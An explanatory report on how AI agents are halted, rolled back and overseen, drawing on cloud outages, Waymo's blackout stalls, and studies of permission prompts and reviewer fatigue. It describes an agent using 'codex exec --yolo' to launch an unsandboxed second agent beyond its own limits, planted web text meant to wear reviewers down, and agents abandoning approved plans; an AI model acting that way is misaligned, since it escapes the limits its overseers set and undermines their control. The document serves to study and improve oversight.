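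Even a plant that is off may not be in a safe state. In 2002, a distillation column at a chemical works in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after workers had shut it down, injuring three people. The workers thought they had isolated the column, but it still held about 1,200 gallons of a chemical used to make dyes, and steam leaking through the valves heated the chemical until it decomposed.

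### What a halted agent leaves behind

Software is easier to stop than a chemical plant because a halted program makes no more calls and the files it has written stay as they are. The problems come from what the agent changed or started before it stopped.

Suppose the engineer's overnight chores include moving customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent works in ten equal batches, copying each batch and then deleting the originals. After the sixth batch, the permission check crashes and the software halts the run. Six batches are now in the new table and four are still in the old one, so a program that reads only one table will miss some customers.

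The agent may also have taken a lock, which prevents other programs from changing the records while it works. If it stops without releasing the lock, those programs may wait until someone notices. A server it rented for the job keeps running and costing money, and a temporary password it created keeps working. Programmers call these leaked resources.

Failing closed can make this worse. The call that releases the lock may have to pass the same permission check as every other call, so the agent can't clean up when the check is down. A designer can avoid this by approving some clean-up actions in advance. The Cruise crash is a reason to keep the list of approved actions short, because an automatic manoeuvre based on a wrong picture of the situation can do more damage than staying put. Releasing a lock that the run itself took, after undoing any unfinished change, is a good candidate for the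 list, but deleting whatever looks temporary is not.

Stopping one agent may also leave others running. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated, so that an overseer can stop them all. It also recommends having a safe procedure for resuming after an unwarranted stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes reversing an agent's actions in its definition of interruptibility, and makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for both halting the agent and reversing harmful effects. Perez observes that legal instruments such as the EU AI Act, which mentions coming to a halt in a "safe state", rarely specify what counts as one.

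*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, offers a more concrete standard. To pass its interruption test, an agent must stop changing things, hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, report that it has paused, and wait for explicit permission to resume. It fails if it acknowledges the interruption but keeps working. This describes a pause well, but a saved checkpoint doesn't make a half-moved customer table usable.

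Some agents cannot safely pause for long. An agent that continually adjusts the cooling in a data center is more like an aircraft than a train, because the building keeps heating up after the agent stops. A designer can make halting it safe by adding a fail-operational fallback, such as an ordinary thermostat that takes over at a fixed setting.

### Creating safe places to stop

Deciding in advance where a run can stop solves much of the problem. In the customer example, the gap between two batches is a safe stopping point if other programs can read both tables in the meantime. The software can also check the permissions for all ten batches before starting the first, so that a missing permission stops the job before it has changed anything. A check that passes at midnight can still fail at two, so checking early reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

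Designers can put locks and rented machines on leases, which expire unless the agent keeps renewing them. If the agent halts, the lock is released or the rental ends, much as a train's air brakes engage when they lose pressure. This works less well in the middle of a batch, where an expired lease would let other programs use half-changed records.

#### Transactions

Databases handle that case with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the program stops before the final step, called the commit, the database discards the changes and releases the locks. If the agent had copied and deleted each batch within one transaction, a crash partway through would have left that batch in the old table.

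An agent also edits files, runs commands and sends messages, which a database transaction doesn't cover. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, extend the idea to a whole task. Their system makes the agent's local changes in a separate copy called shadow state, and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. At the end it examines everything together, then either commits the lot or throws it away. They write the condition for a commit as

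commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

Here *T* is the task, and *C*ₜ is the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at the time of the commit. *E* is the set of external effects, which must still be in the outbox. *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions, which the system must still be able to undo. Because *C*ₜ uses the agent's authority at commit time, a permission withdrawn during the task no longer counts.

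If an agent under Cordon halts before the commit, its local changes can be discarded and nobody outside has received anything. Chen and colleagues tested rollback on five scripted runs. Work could resume correctly in all 15 checks, and the median rollback took about 4 milliseconds. In a separate test of 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped all 45 before the harmful effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. The rollback test is small, and scripted runs are tidier than real ones, but it shows the mechanism can be fast enough for everyday use.

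The outbox is limited because some tasks need an outside answer before they can continue. An agent can't book a hotel near a conference until the conference has confirmed its place. Such a task has to release some effects early, and after each release the agent can no longer stop without consequences.

#### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved state that a run can return to. The newest checkpoint is sometimes the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a document. Checkpoint A contains approved work, and the later checkpoint B contains an experimental edit that failed a required check. The agent should resume from A if the approval still applies.

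The checkpoint also has to cover more than the conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting recent turns from the agent's transcript doesn't undo a file it wrote or a request it sent. Deletion can also leave behind intermediate results that the server running the model stored to save time when it processed the text. In 25 of 63 audited cases, stored results from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision after the text was gone. Rebuilding the stored results fixed every case. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

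Rollback is least reliable for effects outside the system, such as payments. If an agent pays a bill and then crashes, restoring a checkpoint from before the payment erases the agent's record of it, and the agent may pay again. The bank may not recognise the second request as a repeat, because a language model can write it differently. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. It proposes logging irreversible effects separately and checking that log on every restore. This works only if the system has correctly identified which effects are irreversible, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

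Few systems offer even the simpler forms of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent memory and found some kind of rollback mechanism in 27. The count includes mechanisms that revert a stored fact or compensate for a half-finished task, which is easier than undoing a payment. Tallam calls clean rollback after actions with outside effects the hardest implementation problem in the five-plane architecture.

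Once an action has taken effect outside the system, the agent can only compensate for it, for example with a refund or a correction. Whether that works depends on the other party. A bank may return a mistaken transfer, but someone who has read an email can't be made to forget it.

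## What halting and waiting cost

An agent that stops cleanly, releasing its locks and undoing its half-finished changes, still leaves its task unfinished. A designer can treat the unfinished task as a harm and compare it with the harm that the permission check prevents.

Suppose a check is down, and the rules forbid a share *q* of the actions that agents attempt in the meantime. Blocking a legitimate action costs *c* on average, and letting a forbidden one run costs *d*. Failing closed then costs (1 − *q*)*c* per attempt, while failing open costs *qd*. Failing open is cheaper when

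*q* < *c* / (*c* + *d*).

If blocking a legitimate action wastes $1 of time and allowing a forbidden one does $10,000 of damage, failing open loses less money on average only when fewer than about one attempt in 10,000 is forbidden. If both mistakes cost $1, failing open loses less whenever most attempts are legitimate.

The length of the breakdown cancels out, so a more reliable check lowers the cost of either default but doesn't change which one costs less. In practice, *c* often grows during a long breakdown. A shop that can ignore a one-minute delay, for example, may lose a morning's sales in three hours. *q* rises if attackers can cause the breakdown or wait for it.

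### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Companies that rent computing from Google Cloud constantly send it requests, for example to read a file or start a machine. A system called Service Control helps check that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota, the amount of a service the customer may use. A fault in this system stopped requests around the world, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata, a customer, reproduces on its status page in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

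On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time so that engineers could catch problems early. But the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed during the rollout, so the gradual release did not test it.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a policy of that kind with some of its fields blank. Google's database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code crashed when it tried to read the blank fields because it had no error handling. Whenever Service Control restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

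Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes they had switched off the faulty code, and the smaller regions began to recover. One large region in the central United States took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Service Control lacked the usual safeguard, randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after each failure.

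Google took about an hour to post its first public notice, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so the outage also left them unable to see what was wrong.

Public accounts mostly report the loss in hours. GitLab, which hosts software projects, spent 2 hours and 56 minutes at Severity 1, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify and MailChimp among the other companies affected and says the knock-on effects lasted about seven hours.

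Requests also failed in different ways. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, found that some requests timed out and others returned server errors. Spotify's requests kept returning error 401, which normally means the sender lacks authorisation. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control read the blank fields without crashing and treated them as "no permissions".

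An agent that retries after a crash but gives up after a refusal would have given up on Spotify's requests, although nobody had withdrawn any permission. A permission check that reads damaged data can return a denial that looks ordinary, so the agent's software also needs another way to detect failures, such as watching for a sudden rise in denials across many unrelated tasks.

### Which checks should fail open

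Google promised to divide Service Control into separate modules and make it fail open, so it could still serve requests when one of its checks failed. Its engineers had already done something similar by hand during the outage. According to Google's first statement, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, they restored service by bypassing the quota check.

Failing open suits a quota check. Most customers are within their quotas at any moment, so *q* is small. A customer who exceeds a quota for an hour uses some extra capacity, which Google can measure and charge for afterwards, so *d* is usually small too. But *d* can be large when a quota protects a shared service from overload, or when a customer relies on it to limit their own spending. An agent caught in a loop could run up a large bill while its spending cap isn't working. A prepaid balance would limit the damage, since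 the money runs out even if the cap fails.

If an identity check fails open, a stranger may get the same access as the owner, and the damage can be permanent. Failing open is also harder to implement for an identity check than for a quota check, which only has to return yes or no. An identity check also has to return who is making the request, and without that the software can't determine whose files to open.

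Separating the modules matters as much as the new default. When one program handles both quota and authorisation, a blank quota field can stop every request, and letting requests skip that program would also let them skip authorisation.

Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for websites, had to deal with both kinds of check on the same day. Google's outage disabled part of a storage system that many Cloudflare products used. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes what happened to each product during the next 2 hours and 28 minutes.

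Cloudflare Access controls who can log in to a company's internal applications. Cloudflare designed it to fail closed when it can't retrieve a user's identity or the customer's policy. When that happened, every identity-based login failed. This was disruptive, but failing open would have been worse, because customers use Access to keep strangers out of internal systems. Remote command-line sessions that were already open didn't fail closed, however. They stayed open but couldn't save their command logs.

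For Turnstile, which tests whether a website's visitors are human, Cloudflare's staff instead switched off some of the calls that depended on the broken storage, so that visitors could continue. This meant that someone could use a valid Turnstile token several times instead of once. A bot still had to pass the test to get its first token, so Cloudflare gave up limited protection to keep its customers' websites usable.

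When a check has to fail closed, the remaining way to reduce disruption is to make the check break less often. Cloudflare had moved the storage system to a single outside provider earlier that year. *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) says the company knew this increased the risk. After the outage, Cloudflare sped up work to remove the dependence on any one provider.

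### Cloudflare's two outages in late 2025

Cloudflare had two more large outages that year, both starting in systems meant to improve security. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes a Cloudflare product that scores every request on how likely it is to come from a bot. On 18 November, a file that the scoring software reads grew past a fixed limit of 200 entries. The software crashed, and so did the program that carried customers' traffic, so visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours.

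On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's staff switched off an internal testing tool that was getting in the way as they protected customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served failed for 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats both the rushed fix and the choice between failing open and failing closed as trade-offs between security and reliability.

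Cloudflare (2025) responded by committing to "fail-open" error handling. If a configuration file is damaged, the software will log the error and either return to a known good state or pass the traffic without a score. Cloudflare also expected to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed for some services. Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) said the failed bot module should have let traffic through by default.

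This seems right for bot scores. Running a website without them for an hour may let in some scrapers and spam, but that is better than returning only errors, which makes the site useless to everyone.

By May 2026, Cloudflare had made the policy more selective. It now tries to "fail stale" first, using the last configuration that worked. If there isn't one, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none for the product. Failing stale would have prevented most of the November outage, because an hour-old list of bot characteristics is nearly as good as a new one. It is riskier for permissions, because some may have been withdrawn since.

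Passing traffic without a score can also block real visitors. In November, customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no crash, but every request received a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have blocked many real visitors, even though the module itself let everything through. A designer who makes one component fail open has to check how the next one handles the result.

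Both outages lasted longer because Cloudflare's own access controls kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. Customers had a similar problem in November because the dashboard's login page relied on Turnstile, which was down. Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026. Anyone running agents needs a similar backup, because if the command that stops an agent or restores its policy file has to pass the broken check, failing closed also locks out the people who could fix it.

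### A blackout full of questions

The agent can also ask a person and wait. This causes little delay when questions are rare and answers come quickly. Both were normally true for Waymo's driverless taxis until 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistance worker that it is safe to proceed, and stays put until it gets an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations out of caution in its early days, when it had fewer cars. They had worked during smaller power cuts.

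According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They coped well for the first few hours, and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals over the day. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

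Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't continue without outside help, or nearly two per car. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Still, most of the stopped cars could apparently have driven on, and the delay in answering seems to have been a large part of the problem.

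San Francisco's emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo. They called its hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

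Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That seems fair, because it was reasonable for each car to stop and send a request, and the harm came from many cars doing it at once.

### How a queue grows

Delays grow quickly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If 60 requests arrive every minute and the staff can answer 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A new request then waits 15 minutes while the staff answer the 600 ahead of it.

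More generally, if requests arrive at a rate *λ* and the staff answer them at a lower rate *μ*, then after a time *t* a new request waits

(*λ* − *μ*)*t* / *μ*.

The queue also outlasts the surge. If arrivals drop to 20 a minute after the half hour, the queue shrinks by 20 a minute and takes another half hour to clear. If arrivals drop only to 35, it takes two hours. This may help explain why reports kept coming in after Waymo had suspended its service, although the company still had many cars to park or bring home.

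A timeout limits the wait but leaves some requests unanswered. Suppose each request expires after ten minutes and the staff answer the oldest first. The wait reaches ten minutes after 20 minutes. From then on, a third of the requests expire, and the rest are answered just before the deadline. If the staff answered the newest first, the same number would expire, but most of the others would be answered almost at once. Under either rule, the default for unanswered requests now applies to a third of all requests. A designer who expected to use that default once a month might not have chosen it carefully.

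#### Queues without a surge

Queues form even when the staff can keep up on average, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose one reviewer takes a minute on average to answer a request. Under the simplest standard model, in which requests arrive at random and the time for each answer varies randomly too, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a new request is:

| Requests per hour | Average wait |
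|---|---|
| 30 | 1 minute |
| 48 | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 19 minutes |
| 60 or more | Grows without limit |

When a reviewer is busy 95% of the time, each agent waits 19 minutes for a one-minute decision. Short waits require a reviewer who is idle for much of the day, which many employers will find hard to justify.

#### When every agent asks at once

These figures are still based on the assumption that agents ask questions independently of one another. The worst queues form when one cause makes many agents ask at the same time.

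Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each ask about one question an hour, and a reviewer can answer two a minute. If the agents ask independently, the reviewer gets about 100 questions an hour and can handle 120. An hour with more than 130 questions would be rare. But if a shared credential expires and all 100 agents ask about it in the same minute, the last agent waits 50 minutes for an answer, and any unrelated question that arrives in the meantime has to wait behind them.

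Power cuts and storms can both halt driverless taxis. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams in November 2026 because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

Staffing for the worst hour is expensive. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is roughly one worker for every 43 cars, which is probably more than enough on an ordinary day. Even if all 70 had worked only on San Francisco during the blackout, each would have been responsible for about 12 cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.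 She and Koopman also want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

Waymo mostly chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests about dark signals. It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests. In the earlier example, cutting requests from 60 to 40 a minute would stop the queue from growing without extra staff.

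A similar approach should work for the 100 agents with the expired credential. The software can group identical questions so that the reviewer answers only once. A wrong answer would then apply to all 100 agents, so grouping is safest when the requests really are the same and the action is easy to undo.

### How waiting wears away the boundary

The people who use coding agents have another way to shorten the queue, which is to stop the agent from asking.

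Manual approval can interrupt a user often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Of these, 720 went outside the sandbox and would have interrupted the user under manual approval. At half a minute each, answering them would take six hours, and the agent would also sit idle whenever the user was doing something else. Many such requests are for mundane actions, like a network call or a simple Python script.

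The same article argues, under the heading "Approval friction harms security", that users respond to approval prompts in ways that weaken the protection. Some switch to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox enforces nothing. Others write rules that are far too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command that begins with "python". Others keep the prompts but approve commands they don't understand.

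A rule that allows every Python command is nearly the same as having no boundary, because a single command can delete a folder or send its contents to another computer. Trębacz and colleagues also found a configuration file that always allowed the command "codex exec --yolo". That command starts a second agent without approval prompts or a sandbox, so the first agent could use the second to do things its own limits forbid.

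Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of the coding agent's active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command outright, and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much.

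The wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly half of all users have effectively removed the boundary for shell commands, and in the second, about a quarter have. Either share is large for a safeguard that is supposed to be on by default.

About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% is a loose measure because it counts people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command along with people who bypass every prompt. The 25% is more informative, since those sessions started with no permission prompts.

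Both companies published these accounts to promote an automated reviewer that replaces most of the prompts, so they had a reason to make manual approval look bad. Annoyance with the prompts is the most likely explanation for much of the loosening, but the figures don't prove it, and some users may run their agents in disposable environments where a mistake hardly matters. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the automated reviewer because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Plant operators also bypass safety functions that trip too often.

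A designer can include this in the comparison between a strict check and a lenient one. If a check stops a share *r* of harmful actions when it is on, and users switch it off in a share *b* of sessions, it stops

(1 − *b*)*r*

of them overall, assuming that harmful actions are equally common in both kinds of session. A strict check that stops 95% but is off in a quarter of sessions stops about 71%. A more lenient one that stops 85% and is off in only 5% of sessions stops about 81%. The stricter check is better on paper and worse in use.

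This argument works only if leniency keeps users from switching the check off, which the published figures don't establish. It also applies mainly where users control the setting. An employer can disable bypass mode for everyone, but employees still have to answer the prompts, and they may answer less carefully over time.

Allow rules can remain after the reason for them has gone. Someone who allowed every Python command during a busy week in March may still have that rule in October. Anthropic's automated mode deals with this by ignoring any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so those commands go to the reviewer. It leaves the settings file unchanged, and the rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

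### What fewer interruptions are worth

In OpenAI's snapshot, an automated reviewer reduced the stops from 720 to three. Trębacz and colleagues put the general reduction at roughly 200-fold, though it depends on the task and the sandbox settings. These figures measure how often the agent stops, not how much more useful work it finishes. Removing a prompt saves little time if the user was already reading each one within seconds, but it saves the whole night if the agent would have asked its first question at midnight and waited until morning.

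Anthropic says that among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who have adopted auto mode, users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code).

This is a vendor's comparison of people who chose to adopt its product, not a controlled trial. Keen users of coding agents probably adopt new features sooner, and they may already have been producing more pull requests. If they were already producing 15% more, the mode itself would account for an increase of only about 9%. Some of the others may also have been using bypass mode, which has no prompts to wait for. In that case, the comparison would understate the benefit of removing prompts. A pull request can also be large or trivial, and the team may reject it.

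A company with enough engineers could measure the effect by randomly assigning teams to manual approval or automated review for a month, then counting the finished tasks still in use some weeks later and any damage the agents did. It should also record how many people in each group turned off their prompts, because if a quarter of the manual-approval group's sessions run in bypass mode, the experiment isn't a fair test of manual approval.

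## What a person's approval is worth

Waiting for a person's approval is worthwhile only if that person stops some of the harmful actions. To do that, they must be available while the answer still matters, understand the request, pay attention to it, and be free to refuse it.

Suppose the overnight agent asks to delete 3,000 rows from a table called "cust_tmp_2". An engineer who is asleep can't stop it, and one who is awake may not know whether the table holds test data, or may know but click "approve" while reading email. Even an engineer who spots a problem may approve the deletion because refusing would delay a release due in ten minutes. Refusing is easier when it disrupts little, which is one reason *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools let users reject a single action without rejecting the agent's whole approach.

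If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it hold, the person stops 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of harmful requests. If the attention condition holds only 20% of the time and the others stay at 90%, the figure falls to about 15%. Even if the other three always held, it would rise only to 20%, so a designer can't make up for lost attention by improving them.

### One planted command

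In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

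The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. The remaining combinations follow from these figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
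| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so the testers added almost nothing. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed. They caught six, which suggests that the commands the classifier got wrong were hard for people too. Redundant detectors in a chemical plant have the same weakness when their failures share a cause.

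Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the late group may also have contained more careless testers to begin with, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared.

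The experiment has other limits. The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong click had no consequences for them, and a developer with access to a live database may be more careful. On the other hand, people are usually more careful when they know someone is watching, so the testers may have been more careful than they would be in ordinary work. Each tester saw only one command, and its danger was obvious, so the result doesn't show how people and the classifier would compare on subtler dangers. The result comes from the company that makes the classifier.

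The classifier doesn't seem to achieve its high catch rate by blocking everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate test on 10,000 real actions, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Still, the gap is too large for these limits to explain easily. Developers who caught such commands three times as often as the testers would catch about 41% of them, less than half the classifier's rate. Anthropic nevertheless tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense if such reviews are rare and careful, but less so if the reviewer has already answered 50 other prompts that afternoon.

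### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and treats this as a sign that many click reflexively. They may well do so, but the approval rate doesn't prove it, because most requests are for routine commands that a careful person would approve too.

Let *q* be the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful requests that the user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. The approval rate is then

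1 − *qr* − (1 − *q*)*f*.

Let *r* be the share of harmful requests that users reject. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, raising *r* from 13.6% to 100% lowers the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the approval rate barely distinguishes an excellent reviewer from a poor one. It mostly reflects *f*, how often users reject harmless requests they don't want. Experimenters can measure *r* directly by planting harmful commands, because they already know those commands should be rejected.

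The same problem affects comparisons over time. Anthropic earlier reported an approval rate of 93%. The rise to 97% could mean users became less careful, newer models make more sensible requests, or the company counted differently.

Users also oversee agents outside the approval prompts, by interrupting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop a bad run if the user is watching and the harmful action takes long enough for them to react.

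Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which shows that the same people will read and refuse some kinds of request. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, arrives before the agent has started, and concerns things the user has opinions about. But a developer who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong library hasn't caught a danger. The 39% is closer to a measure of how often users want changes than of how often they catch dangers, and comparing the two would require planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users object.

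### Rare dangers and familiar warnings

People are more likely to miss a target when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it is a concern for airport staff who search bags for weapons and for radiologists who search scans for tumours.

Part of the effect is reasonable. Suppose a request looks *L* times as typical of harmful requests as of harmless ones. Using *c* for the cost of blocking a harmless action and *d* for the damage a harmful one does, as before, a reviewer should refuse when

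*L* > (1 − *q*)*c* / (*qd*).

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and both mistakes do equal damage, the reviewer should refuse only when *L* is above 999, meaning the request looks almost unmistakably harmful. If a harmful action does 10,000 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.1, and the reviewer should refuse anything that doesn't look clearly harmless. A person who considers how rare the danger is, but not how bad it would be, will approve nearly everything, and Anthropic's testers faced no damage themselves.

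Reviewers also learn little from mistaken approvals, which often have no visible result. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), participants were just as willing to delegate tasks to an agent after watching it work under privacy and security attacks as they had been before. This may be because they didn't notice the attacks.

Security researchers saw similar problems long before AI agents. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. They also cite studies of habituation, in which people paid less attention to warnings after seeing them repeatedly. With agents, the problem is usually called "approval fatigue", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes to users having to approve prompt after prompt just to keep the agent working.

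An attacker could cause this fatigue deliberately. According to the Singapore Consensus, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries. For instance, text planted on a web page might lead an agent to make 40 routine requests before a harmful one.

### People who supervise agents

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and let them choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were describing their own behaviour, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

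In the same survey, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is somewhat encouraging, since people seem to pay more attention when a request looks riskier, but it helps only when they can recognize the risk.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily spotted faults that made a check fail, but they often missed faults in code that passed the checks, and remained confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the fault. A permission request is more like a fault that passes the checks, because nothing has gone wrong yet when the user sees it.

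People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

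That is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, and the set-up probably explains much of the difference. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal. Some approvals were hardly mistakes. For example, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the blocking rate rises to about 68%.

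People can refuse an agent's request when they understand it and problems are common. A designer can write requests in plain language, but harmful requests will hopefully be rare in real use, so the second condition may not hold.

### Better questions

#### Fewer prompts

The most popular remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends its reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer tires. Suppose the 20 riskiest requests each day include 80% of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer catches half of those. The reviewer then stops 40% of all harmful actions, even though the other requests run without review. If the same person had to review all 500 requests and caught only 10% of the harmful ones, more harmful actions would get through. The argument is sound if attention falls that steeply, but the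 paper's results come from a model, not from tests on people.

Yan did test people, with less encouraging results. One group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or 40%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so setting rules in advance had mostly postponed the decision. When those rules prompted them about overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds.

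In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and left ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9%, no better than those who answered all 18 prompts. A session of 18 prompts is probably too short to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help over a long working day. But the result suggests that removing harmless prompts isn't enough to make people judge the remaining ones better.

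Which prompts to keep also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) proposes choosing between deny, allow and ask rules by how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. The proposal comes without user data, but it fits what practitioners say about where they look most carefully.

#### Approving a plan

People scrutinise plans more than single commands, so a designer might ask for approval once, for the whole plan, but agents don't always keep to their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analysed 2,646 coding sessions and found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. A typical plan had six steps and a typical session had 59 actions, so even an agent that follows its plan makes many choices the plan doesn't mention.

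Most departures from a plan are probably harmless, since how far an agent strayed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later had to change the agent's code. But approving "clean up the test data" can't count as approving whatever command the agent later picks. Plan approval works better as an addition to an enforced boundary than as a replacement for one.

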